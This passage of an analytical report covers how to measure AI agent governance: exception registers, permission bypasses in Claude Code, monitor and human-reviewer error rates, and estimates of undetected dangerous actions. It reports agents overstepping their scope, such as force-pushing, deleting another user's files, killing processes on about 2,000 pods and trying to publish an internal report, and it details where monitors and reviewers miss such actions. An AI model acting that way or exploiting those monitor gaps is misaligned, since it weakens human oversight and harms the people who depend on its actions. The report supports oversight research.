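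The other two authorities still apply, though each has a limited reach. *Control 2.6*, a page of the same GitHub framework that its maintainers checked in May 2026, has the new bank citations and keeps both. Sections 302 and 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) deal with internal controls over financial reporting. They matter for agents that affect financial data or reporting, so an agent that writes marketing copy would normally fall outside them. *3110. Supervision*, from the US broker regulator FINRA, requires a firm to supervise "the activities of each associated person", which presumably covers an agent only through the people who use it. FINRA's October 2026 agenda listed pending changes to its supervision rules, mostly about branch offices and remote inspections, and AI guidance that it was still drafting.

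In the examiners' framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much the agent decides for itself and how closely people oversee it. By this standard, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Using these criteria would improve the zones in *Control 3.12*. A company that sorted its agents only by who uses them might let one administrator approve a 90-day exception for a personal assistant with access to the payment system.

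### Six measures

The table defines the most useful monthly measures. The results are invented. For simplicity, each of the 40 agents has one exception, always to the rule on outside addresses.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions | Exceptions whose agents still run without the control at the end of the month | 40 |
| New and closed | Exceptions that began, and exceptions that ended with the control restored or the agent retired | 9 new, 6 closed |
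| Age | Days since the first approval (median and oldest) | 75 and 300 |
| Share past expiry | Open exceptions past their expiry date ÷ open exceptions | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Renewals | Open exceptions renewed at least once, and more than twice | 14 and 3 |
| Share of activity | Consequential actions by agents with an open exception ÷ all consequential actions | 60,000 of 100,000 (60%) |

An exception counts as open while the agent is still operating without the required control, whatever its status in the register. *Control 3.12* makes exceptions expire automatically, but marking a record "expired" doesn't necessarily restore the control that was waived. If the company counted only records marked "approved", the total would leave out the eight expired exceptions even though their agents were still operating as before.

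The number of exceptions open at the end of the month should equal the number open at the start, plus those added, minus those closed. The company began the month with 37 open exceptions, added 9 and closed 6, which leaves 40. These counts also help check whether the time limits work. If nine exceptions are added every month and none stays open for more than three months, only about 27 can be open at once. The company has 40, so either some have stayed open longer or more were added in earlier months. The oldest has been open for 300 days, so at least one has exceeded the limit.

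An owner could keep the renewal count at zero by letting each exception lapse and applying again. *Control 3.12* allows no grace period after expiry unless the owner requests a new exception, and a new exception starts with a renewal count of zero. The register would then show a series of young, unrenewed exceptions. Measuring age from the first approval for the same agent and rule avoids this problem.

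The 60% share of activity is an upper limit on the work that relies on an exception. The purchasing agent might take 1,500 consequential actions in a month and visit an unlisted website for only 40 of them. Counting those 40 requires logs that record when the missing control would have applied. The 60% figure is easier to collect and still worth reporting, because only the agent's own choices keep the number at 40.

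### Three compliance rates from the same agents

Of the company's 200 agents, 150 comply with the rule on outside addresses, 40 hold an exception and 10 violate the rule. The company can calculate a compliance rate from these numbers in three ways. The last column shows the rate if the company also grants exceptions to the 10 violators and changes nothing else.

| Treatment of agents with exceptions | Calculation | Compliance | After 10 more exceptions |
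|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the calculation | 150 of 160 | 94% | 100% |
| Counted as compliant | 190 of 200 | 95% | 100% |
| Counted as not compliant | 150 of 200 | 75% | 75% |

Ten approvals are enough to produce 100% compliance under two of the formulas, even though 50 agents can still connect to any address. Only the 75% figure measures the share of agents that have the control. The 95% figure is also useful because it includes the agents that have permission to run without it.

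Counting the eight expired exceptions as violations also lowers the two more lenient compliance rates. The company then has 32 agents with valid exceptions and 18 violators. Compliance falls from 94% to 89% if the company leaves out agents with valid exceptions, and from 95% to 91% if it counts them as compliant. The strict rate stays at 75% because it already counts every agent with an exception as noncompliant, whether or not the exception has expired.

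These rates all give each agent equal weight, regardless of how many actions it takes. The 40 agents with exceptions take 60,000 of the 100,000 consequential actions, and the 10 violators take 5,000. The 150 compliant agents take the other 35,000, so the control covers only 35% of consequential actions. Agents with exceptions average 1,500 consequential actions a month, compared with about 233 for compliant agents. This pattern is plausible in a real company, since a busy agent that does varied work is more likely to encounter a rule that interferes with it.

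Some of the agents behind the remaining 65% of actions have compensating controls, so that whole share shouldn't be called unprotected. If staff have verified the substitute safeguards for agents that take 45,000 of the 60,000 actions under exceptions, the report could give four shares: 35% under the standard control, 45% under a verified substitute, 15% under an exception with an unverified substitute, and 5% in violation. Adding the 35% and the 45% to get "80% covered" would assume that a daily review of connections works as well as blocking them, but a substitute may be weaker than the original control.

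### Effects on other indicators

An exception can lower the policy-violation rate without any change in the agents' behaviour. In the month described earlier, the company's monitors found 150 violations among 70,000 checked actions, and one looping agent committed 120 of them. If those 120 all broke the same rule and the company granted the agent an exception to it, only 30 violations would remain and the rate would fall from 0.21% to 0.04%. The monthly report should show both the 150 actions that broke a rule and the 30 of those that no exception covered.

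The measure of excess privilege can improve for a similar reason. The company's agents have 2,400 permissions, and 900 of them (37.5%) have gone unused for 90 days. If new exceptions add 100 permissions and the agents use all of them, the unused share falls to 36%, even though the agents can now do more.

The company found policy violations in 12 of 400 test scenarios, or 3%. If the test agents ran with every required control switched on, this result applies to the 150 compliant agents but not to the 40 that run without one of those controls. The company would need to test those 40 in the configuration they use in production, including their compensating controls.

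### De facto exceptions in Claude Code

An exception register lists only the exceptions that someone requested. Anthropic has published data on exceptions that users made without requesting them in Claude Code, which normally asked users to approve shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.

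Such a rule can be narrow, for example one that lets the agent run a tool for tidying up code, but most were broader. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run shell commands. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. That growth must eventually slow, since at this pace the share would reach 100% in about a year.

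The 25% is a share of sessions, while the 49.5% is a share of users. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which appears to include anyone who had ever done so. None of the three figures gives the share of actions that ran without a check, since one bypassed session might contain far more commands than another. Whether any of this counts as an exception also depends on the employer's rules, and a hobbyist working alone has no security policy.

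On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a monitor and suspends the broadest standing rules. Anthropic's engineers explain that if those rules stayed active, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the monitor. Narrow rules still apply, and the engineers accept that their list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

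The change makes it harder to count exceptions from settings files. Auto mode suspends the broad rules without changing the files, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A company that counted the rules before and after 14 August could get the same total even if a monitor now checked most of the commands that used to run unchecked. It would also need to record the mode of each session.

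The number of exceptions also depends on how a company words its policy. If the policy requires a person to approve every shell command, each session in auto mode is an exception, but the same session complies if the policy requires a check by either a person or a monitor. Rewording the policy could remove thousands of exceptions from the count in a day, so the report should mark the date of the change.

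The new default didn't apply to users who had pinned a different mode, presumably including those who had pinned the bypass. Customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in when the change took effect. An update of 22 October extended auto mode to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, with a promise to email Enterprise administrators before it became their default. The update includes no newer figures for bypassed sessions or standing rules, so it doesn't show whether the use of either declined after August.

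A company can look for de facto exceptions by comparing the register with the changes made to its systems. *Control 3.12* suggests doing this with Microsoft's audit logs, which record when someone disables a data-protection policy or gives an account more rights. A change with no matching approval is a possible de facto exception. Settings on a developer's own laptop may not appear in a central log, so they need a separate search.

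### When the count rises

Suppose the number of open exceptions rises from 40 to 48 in half a year. The rise may be harmless if it only reflects growth in the number of agents. If the company went from 200 agents to 240 over the same period, it still has 20 exceptions per 100 agents.

Better recording would also raise the exception count. To check for this, the company needs the total number of agents that run without the control, with or without permission. At first there were 50, of which 40 had exceptions and 10 were violators. If a new search again finds 50, but 48 now have exceptions, the number of agents without the control has not grown. The exception count rose only because eight violators obtained permission, and the company now knows more about its agents.

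A badly designed rule tends to produce many requests with the same justification. If 30 of the 48 requests mention suppliers' websites, the company probably needs a quicker way to add suppliers to the approved list. *Control 3.12* recommends reviewing a policy when people keep asking for the same exception. NHIMG's *What should a mature AI governance programme measure beyond written policy?* goes further, claiming that if exceptions are routine, "the control design is wrong". It offers no data, and the claim is too strong because lenient approvers can make exceptions routine even when the rule is sound.

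The experience of Gusto, an Anthropic customer, illustrates how a control can create its own exceptions. Anthropic reports that frequent permission prompts were tiring Gusto's engineers and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely. Claude Code users approved 97% of such prompts anyway. In response, Gusto switched to auto mode. The account comes from the vendor and gives no figures for bypassing before and after the switch, so it doesn't show how well the switch worked.

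The remaining explanation is that the company is managing exceptions less carefully. If so, one would expect more exceptions past their expiry date, more third and fourth renewals, fewer refusals and more unverified compensating controls. It also helps to check the share of consequential actions taken under an exception, because a count of eight new exceptions greatly understates their effect if they raise that share from 60% to 80%. Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a growing company with a bad rule may also have careless approvers.

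### When the count falls

A falling count is good news if teams need fewer exceptions, perhaps because engineers have fixed the software that couldn't meet the rule or the company has retired some of the agents. In that case, the register should show these as the reasons for closure. If most of the reasons are "expired", the company still has to check whether the control was restored.

The count of open exceptions also falls when people stop requesting them. Suppose the company adds a third approver, and open exceptions drop from 40 to 25. A search of the agents' settings then finds 52 agents without the control, up from 50. The number of agents that lack the control and have no recorded exception has risen from 10 to 27, so the company has lost information rather than improved. Comparing the count with the search total shows whether a rise or fall in exceptions is real or due to a change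 in reporting.

Writing an exception into the rule also reduces the count. Claude Code's monitor has built-in carve-outs of this kind. One lets the agent install software packages that a project already lists among its requirements, although a blocking rule would technically match. This is sensible if the action is harmless, and it saves people from requesting the same exception repeatedly. But the count then falls even if the agent takes the action as often as before.

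### Normalisation of deviance

Normalisation of deviance means coming to treat a departure from a standard as normal because it has not yet caused harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the US space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued the flights, and each safe return made it easier to reach the same judgement again.

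In Vaughan's account, these people were mostly following NASA's procedures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had imposed a formal launch constraint because of the seals and then waived it for six flights in a row. Senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the waivers.

The waivers were what this report calls formal exceptions, and managers kept renewing them. A count of violations would have missed them, as would a compliance rate that treated each waiver as compliant. A list of repeated renewals, sent to people outside the project, might have drawn attention to the problem. *Control 3.12* similarly requires an executive's decision for a third renewal and quarterly figures on enterprise exceptions for the board or senior executives.

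Still, a single disaster can't show how often repeated waivers end badly, because investigators study the waivers that came before an accident and rarely the thousands that weren't followed by one. Experience also sometimes shows that a rule was too strict. Renewal counts are therefore a reason to look more closely, but they can't be converted into a probability of harm.

The evidence behind a renewal matters more than the number of renewals. If the purchasing agent's owner writes only that nothing went wrong in the past 30 days, that is little evidence about a failure that might happen once in several years. The owner would make a more convincing case by planting hostile instructions on a test website and showing that the compensating control stopped the agent from obeying them.

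The growing number of standing rules in Claude Code could reflect normalisation, with users relaxing their checks after many harmless commands. But Anthropic's engineers report that many people set up broad rules for convenience, and some may do so on their first day, before they have seen many harmless commands. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Tagging incidents and near misses

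To find out whether exceptions lead to harm, a company has to record the agent's exception status for every incident and near miss. Five values are enough: no exception, a formal exception in force, an expired exception, a de facto exception, and unknown. The record should show the status at the time the agent acted, because if staff look it up later, someone may have closed the exception or approved one after the event.

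A second tag should record whether the missing control could have prevented the event. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads an invoice and enters the wrong bank details for a supplier. The agent has an exception from the rule on outside addresses, but the missing control, a list of approved websites, would not have prevented the mistake. Without the second tag, this event would count as evidence against the exception.

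To compare rates, the company then needs the number of consequential actions for each status. The figures below are invented and cover a year in which activity stays at the level described above. The table groups compliant agents and violators as "other agents" to save space.

| Near misses and consequential actions | Agents with exceptions | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and purchasing | 30 in 600,000 | 6 in 120,000 |
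| Internal records | 1 in 120,000 | 3 in 360,000 |
| All work | 31 in 720,000 | 9 in 480,000 |

Within each kind of work, agents with and without exceptions have the same rate of near misses: 5 per 100,000 consequential actions in payments and purchasing, and 0.8 in internal records. The overall rate for agents with exceptions is more than double that of the others (4.3 compared with 1.9) only because they do most of the riskier work. Revoking the exceptions would therefore not necessarily prevent any near misses.

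Comparing only agents that do the same kind of work can also mislead. If some agents work in purchasing only because their exceptions allow it, the exceptions have increased the amount of risky work, and a comparison within purchasing misses that effect. The company therefore has to know whether the agents were already doing the work before they got their exceptions.

Differences in detection can distort the comparison in either direction. A compensating control is often closer monitoring, so staff will notice near misses that they would overlook in other agents. But an exception may also remove the safeguard that turns a dangerous action into a near miss. If an agent has no monitor to block the action, it either causes an incident or passes unnoticed, and the near-miss rate falls while the risk rises. Near misses and incidents therefore need to appear side by side for each exception status.

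If approvers grant exceptions only to agents with a good record, those agents may have a lower near-miss rate than the rest even if the exceptions make each of them more dangerous. It is better to compare the same agents before, during and after an exception, provided their work stays much the same. This can still mislead if an exception ends because of a bad month, since the next month would probably have been better anyway. With about 40 near misses a year across the company, most agents will have none in any of the three periods, so the comparison has to pool agents with exceptions to the same rule.

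## How far can the monitors and reviewers behind the counts be trusted?

Every count of unsafe actions includes only what was detected. The invented company's 150 violations are the ones its monitors flagged among the 70,000 consequential actions they checked, and its 40 near misses in a year leave out any that nobody noticed. To estimate the number of dangerous actions from these counts, the company has to know how many its monitors and reviewers miss and how many of their alarms are false.

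### Error rates of one monitor

In spring 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model reviews the call again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
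| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents about nine misses, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a larger sample, but its interval still runs from about 0.29% to 0.54%.

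The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If such actions are also hard for a monitor to catch, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The leaks were attempts to send out sensitive data that Anthropic generated for the test, so their 5.7% applies to only one kind of danger. In a later pilot, the safety company Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks on the monitor. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the monitor, but warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

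In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 100 of the invented company's 100,000 consequential actions in a month are dangerous, and that a monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate checks all 100,000.

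| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Only about one in six of the monitor's flags is correct. The monitor rarely flags a harmless action, but there are so many harmless actions that the small share it does flag outnumbers the dangerous ones.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. If there were 1,000 dangerous actions in the month, 68% of the flags would be correct, compared with 2% if there were ten. A company whose agents become safer should therefore expect a larger share of flags to be false alarms, even if the monitor works as well as before.

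By the same arithmetic, the fast filter alone would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous actions instead of 83, but it would also raise almost 8,500 false alarms. The second stage is there to reduce these false alarms. It removes about 8,100 of them but lets ten more dangerous actions through.

False alarms also make it harder to interpret a figure from Gusto, the Anthropic customer that switched to auto mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the monitor is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. We can't tell how many of Gusto's sessions included a useful block without knowing how many calls a typical session contains or how many of the blocks were correct.

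One bad plan can also produce several flags, much as the looping agent produced 120 violations, because a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Correcting the count

If a company knows its monitor's error rates, it can work back from flags to dangerous actions. Flags come from dangerous actions that the monitor catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

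flag rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade the output of other models. In the example, the flag rate is 0.4826% before rounding, so the true rate is (0.4826% − 0.4%) ÷ 0.826 = 0.1%, or 100 dangerous actions.

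The answer is correct because the error rates in the example are assumed. A real company can only estimate them, and small errors in its estimates change the answer a lot. In the table, the number of flags stays the same and one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed miss rate | Estimated dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 17% | 100 |
| 0.45% | 17% | 39 |
| 0.3% | 17% | 221 |
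| 0.4% | 9% | 91 |
| 0.4% | 30% | 119 |

All of these assumptions fit Anthropic's test results. The large uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the estimate, but an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate cuts it by more than half, because 0.05% of 100,000 actions is 50 flags and only 83 flags were correct in the first place. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which also fits the test results, the formula gives a negative number of dangerous actions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. In a security report, "too few to estimate" would be more accurate.

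The correction is much more stable when harmful items are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate the share of agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that contain security vulnerabilities. The classifier missed 17.5% of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the benign ones. The correction raised the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the false-positive rate had been one percentage point higher, the corrected estimate would still have been 25.5%.

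A company whose agents rarely take dangerous actions can avoid the problem by having people check every flag, which in the example means 483 flags a month, or about 16 a day. If the reviewers confirm 83 of them, the company divides 83 by 0.83, the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches, and estimates that there were 100 dangerous actions. This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate, and uncertainty about the miss rate gives a range of about 91 to 119. The estimate depends on the reviewers judging the flags correctly and on the miss rate being right for the company's own agents.

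No correction helps when a monitor raises no flags at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI model that graded them recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A company relying on such a gate would report zero failures every month. Planting a known failure would show whether the gate can register one.

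### Miss rates on different test populations

The 17% miss rate comes from one company's staff and their requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same product on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for DevOps work, such as restarting services and deleting old files, and judged 253 actions that changed something. The monitor missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the 160 actions it checked, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the scope.

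With an 81% miss rate, the 83 confirmed flags in the example would imply about 437 dangerous actions instead of 100. Both rates can be correct because they cover different work. Anthropic's own misses suggest that a monitor has the most trouble judging consent when requests are ambiguous. The 81% also includes edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without consulting the monitor.

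A November 2026 follow-up shows how much the labels matter. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of three coding agents. One request asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the monitor approved.

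Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A careful human reviewer with the same information could not have known those rules either. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and reran the monitors on the same recorded actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed: original request | Missed: rules added | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: rules added |
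|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, all three monitors blocked permitted actions at least as often as out-of-scope ones. The correction formula fails here because its denominator is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable even when the denominator is merely small.

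The monitors' decisions also varied from run to run. When Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the monitor, only one of the 24 got through, but the model refused to give a reasoned verdict on any of the 197 calls that reached the monitor's second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

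A published miss rate is therefore little use to a company without a description of the test. Yang and colleagues recommend stating how the researchers labelled the actions, what the requests said about permission, and what information the monitor could see. The invented company would do best to build a test set from its own requests. Even then, an average miss rate can mislead if the monitor catches careless deletions well but often misses bad payments. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) makes a similar point about online content. Error rates from a convenience sample give the wrong correction for labelling mistakes if the labelling model is less accurate on the riskiest and most widely seen items.

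The same study also suggests that telling agents the rules is an easier improvement than building a better monitor. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But those rules were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, and a company's written rules will have gaps.

### How well people review

If people check the flags or approve actions directly, their error rates matter too. People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in the spring, but this doesn't prove that they aren't reading them. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts.

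A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that agents escalated to it in a sample of internal traffic, but rejected 90.3% of dangerous overeager actions in a synthetic test. The test used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This difference is better evidence of careless clicking, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

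Planting dangerous actions gives a more direct measure. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

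About 17% of people who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The monitor's block rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and some of the drop could come from differences between those who worked through many prompts and those who didn't.

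Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. On their own projects, they would have had something to lose and would have known which files mattered, so they might have caught more. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but it is not an estimate of how often the invented company's engineers would miss them.

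Research on visual search supports the general finding. People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that the effect is hard to reduce. In the invented company's example, only 0.1% of consequential actions are dangerous, a tenth of the lower rate in that task, so its reviewers would be working under much worse conditions.

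Asking people to review more actions can make them less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Every routine request uses some of the attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous one, so the second guard is less safe than it seems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

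A company can measure some of this fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift as reviewers tire. The invented company could compare approval rates for the first ten prompts of a session with those after the fiftieth, and occasionally plant a harmless test prompt to see whether people catch it. It shouldn't expect the planted prompts to solve the problem. According to the full title of the breast-screening paper, catch trials (planted cases) did "not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people read each scan.

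### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was rated 7 or more out of 10 for severity. The share was 2.4% among flagged sessions in auto mode.

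The lower share of serious harm in auto mode does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. The shares are of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions overall, including 24 seriously harmful ones, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if, for example, blocked actions in auto mode caused the systems to flag sessions in which nothing bad had happened.

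Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people who chose it may also have had different tasks or habits from those who kept approving by hand. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their sessions for training and analysis. Harmful sessions that the safety systems failed to flag were absent from both groups. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every severity level it tested, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the cut-off, but this check doesn't correct for how the users and sessions were selected.

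The comparison would be more convincing if a company assigned modes at random and reported serious harm per session or per consequential action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Do raters agree on severity?

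Once someone has found an event, a person or a model has to decide how serious it was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated 10 incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By the usual convention this is only "fair", and many of the incident reports were probably incomplete.

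The two reviewers then discussed their ratings and settled on a consensus. Several AI models agreed with this consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because discussion removes some of the errors in a single person's ratings. The test covered only 10 incidents, so the result supports using a model for a first rating, but not leaving the most serious cases to it.

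Newer models seem to be better reviewers. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI models scored problems in chat conversations from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores were closest to human experts' labels, followed by those of the older o3 and then the still older o1.

Adding AI raters helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes on a text-classification task, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

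Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed a problem. Zhang and colleagues had two people read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight of these. They differed on eight others, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a real defect.

In a monthly report, a change of rater can look like a change in risk. To check for this, the invented company could keep a fixed set of 30 past events and have each new rater or model score them before taking over. If the new scores are a point higher on average, the next rise in "severe" events may be due to the new rater rather than the agents.

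### Estimating what nobody noticed

The two-list method used to estimate the number of unregistered agents also works for events. Suppose the monitor finds 83 dangerous actions in a month, staff independently report 12, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 10 of the 12 events that staff reported, or 83%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is 83 × 12 ÷ 10, or about 100. The two lists contain 85 different events, so about 15 appear on neither.

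The estimate is rough because there were only 12 staff reports. If 9 of them had appeared on both lists, the total would be 111, and with 11 it would be 91. A 95% confidence interval for the share that the monitor caught gives totals from about 87 to 150. The company must also use only confirmed events. If it used all 483 flags instead of the 83 correct ones, it would get about 580.

The method assumes that an event's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. The total comes out too low if staff report events because they saw the monitor's alert, which makes the overlap too large, and too high if they stop reporting whatever the monitor has already blocked. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, describes the first problem. When the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death,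 the doctor who writes the death certificate has probably heard about it from them, so the official lists are not independent.

A harder problem is that some events are difficult for everyone to notice. Anthropic's tester study shows the effect, because the researchers knew the true number of dangerous commands. The monitor caught 937, people caught 143, and both caught 137. The formula therefore gives a total of 978, which implies that 35 commands escaped both, but the true number was 110. People caught 15% of the commands that the monitor also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The formula's total was only 7% too low, but its estimate of the commands that escaped both, which the company would most want to know about, was about two-thirds too low.

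An apparently perfect overlap between a monitor's flags and employees' reports is even easier to misread. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. The formula would then estimate zero missed events, which could be too low because employees are likely to report the most obvious cases, and a monitor should also find those easiest.

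Staff reports can miss most incidents. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries from medicines, voluntary reports contained only 6.1% of the estimated cases, while a search of one group of patients found 75%. A company that relies on reports from busy engineers may have the same problem, and a few hours of searching logs for unreported events could find more than the reports do.

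A third channel helps to show whether the other two depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. User complaints are one candidate, since they can reveal harm that looks harmless in a log. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. The model wrote code that did, and the mistake was discovered only when the user ran it and complained. But if an agent copies a customer list to the wrong internal folder and nobody opens the folder, there may be no alert, staff report or complaint. Adding more channels of this kind will not bring that event into the estimate.

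## What does a change in the near-miss rate mean?

Near misses happen more often than serious incidents, so a change in risk might show up in the near-miss count first. Before interpreting that count, a company has to decide which events qualify as near misses and how close each one came to causing harm.

### When a blocked action counts

A blocked action is a near miss if it was dangerous and no other safeguard would have prevented the harm. Anthropic describes three actions that its monitor stopped inside the company, and they meet this test to different degrees. One was the attempt, described earlier, to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. The harm would have been immediate, and deleting the page later would not have removed copies that others had made. If the report was confidential and no network control would have stopped the upload, this was a near miss.

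In the second case, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster of servers). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. How close this came to serious harm depends on details Anthropic doesn't give, such as how often the jobs saved their progress.

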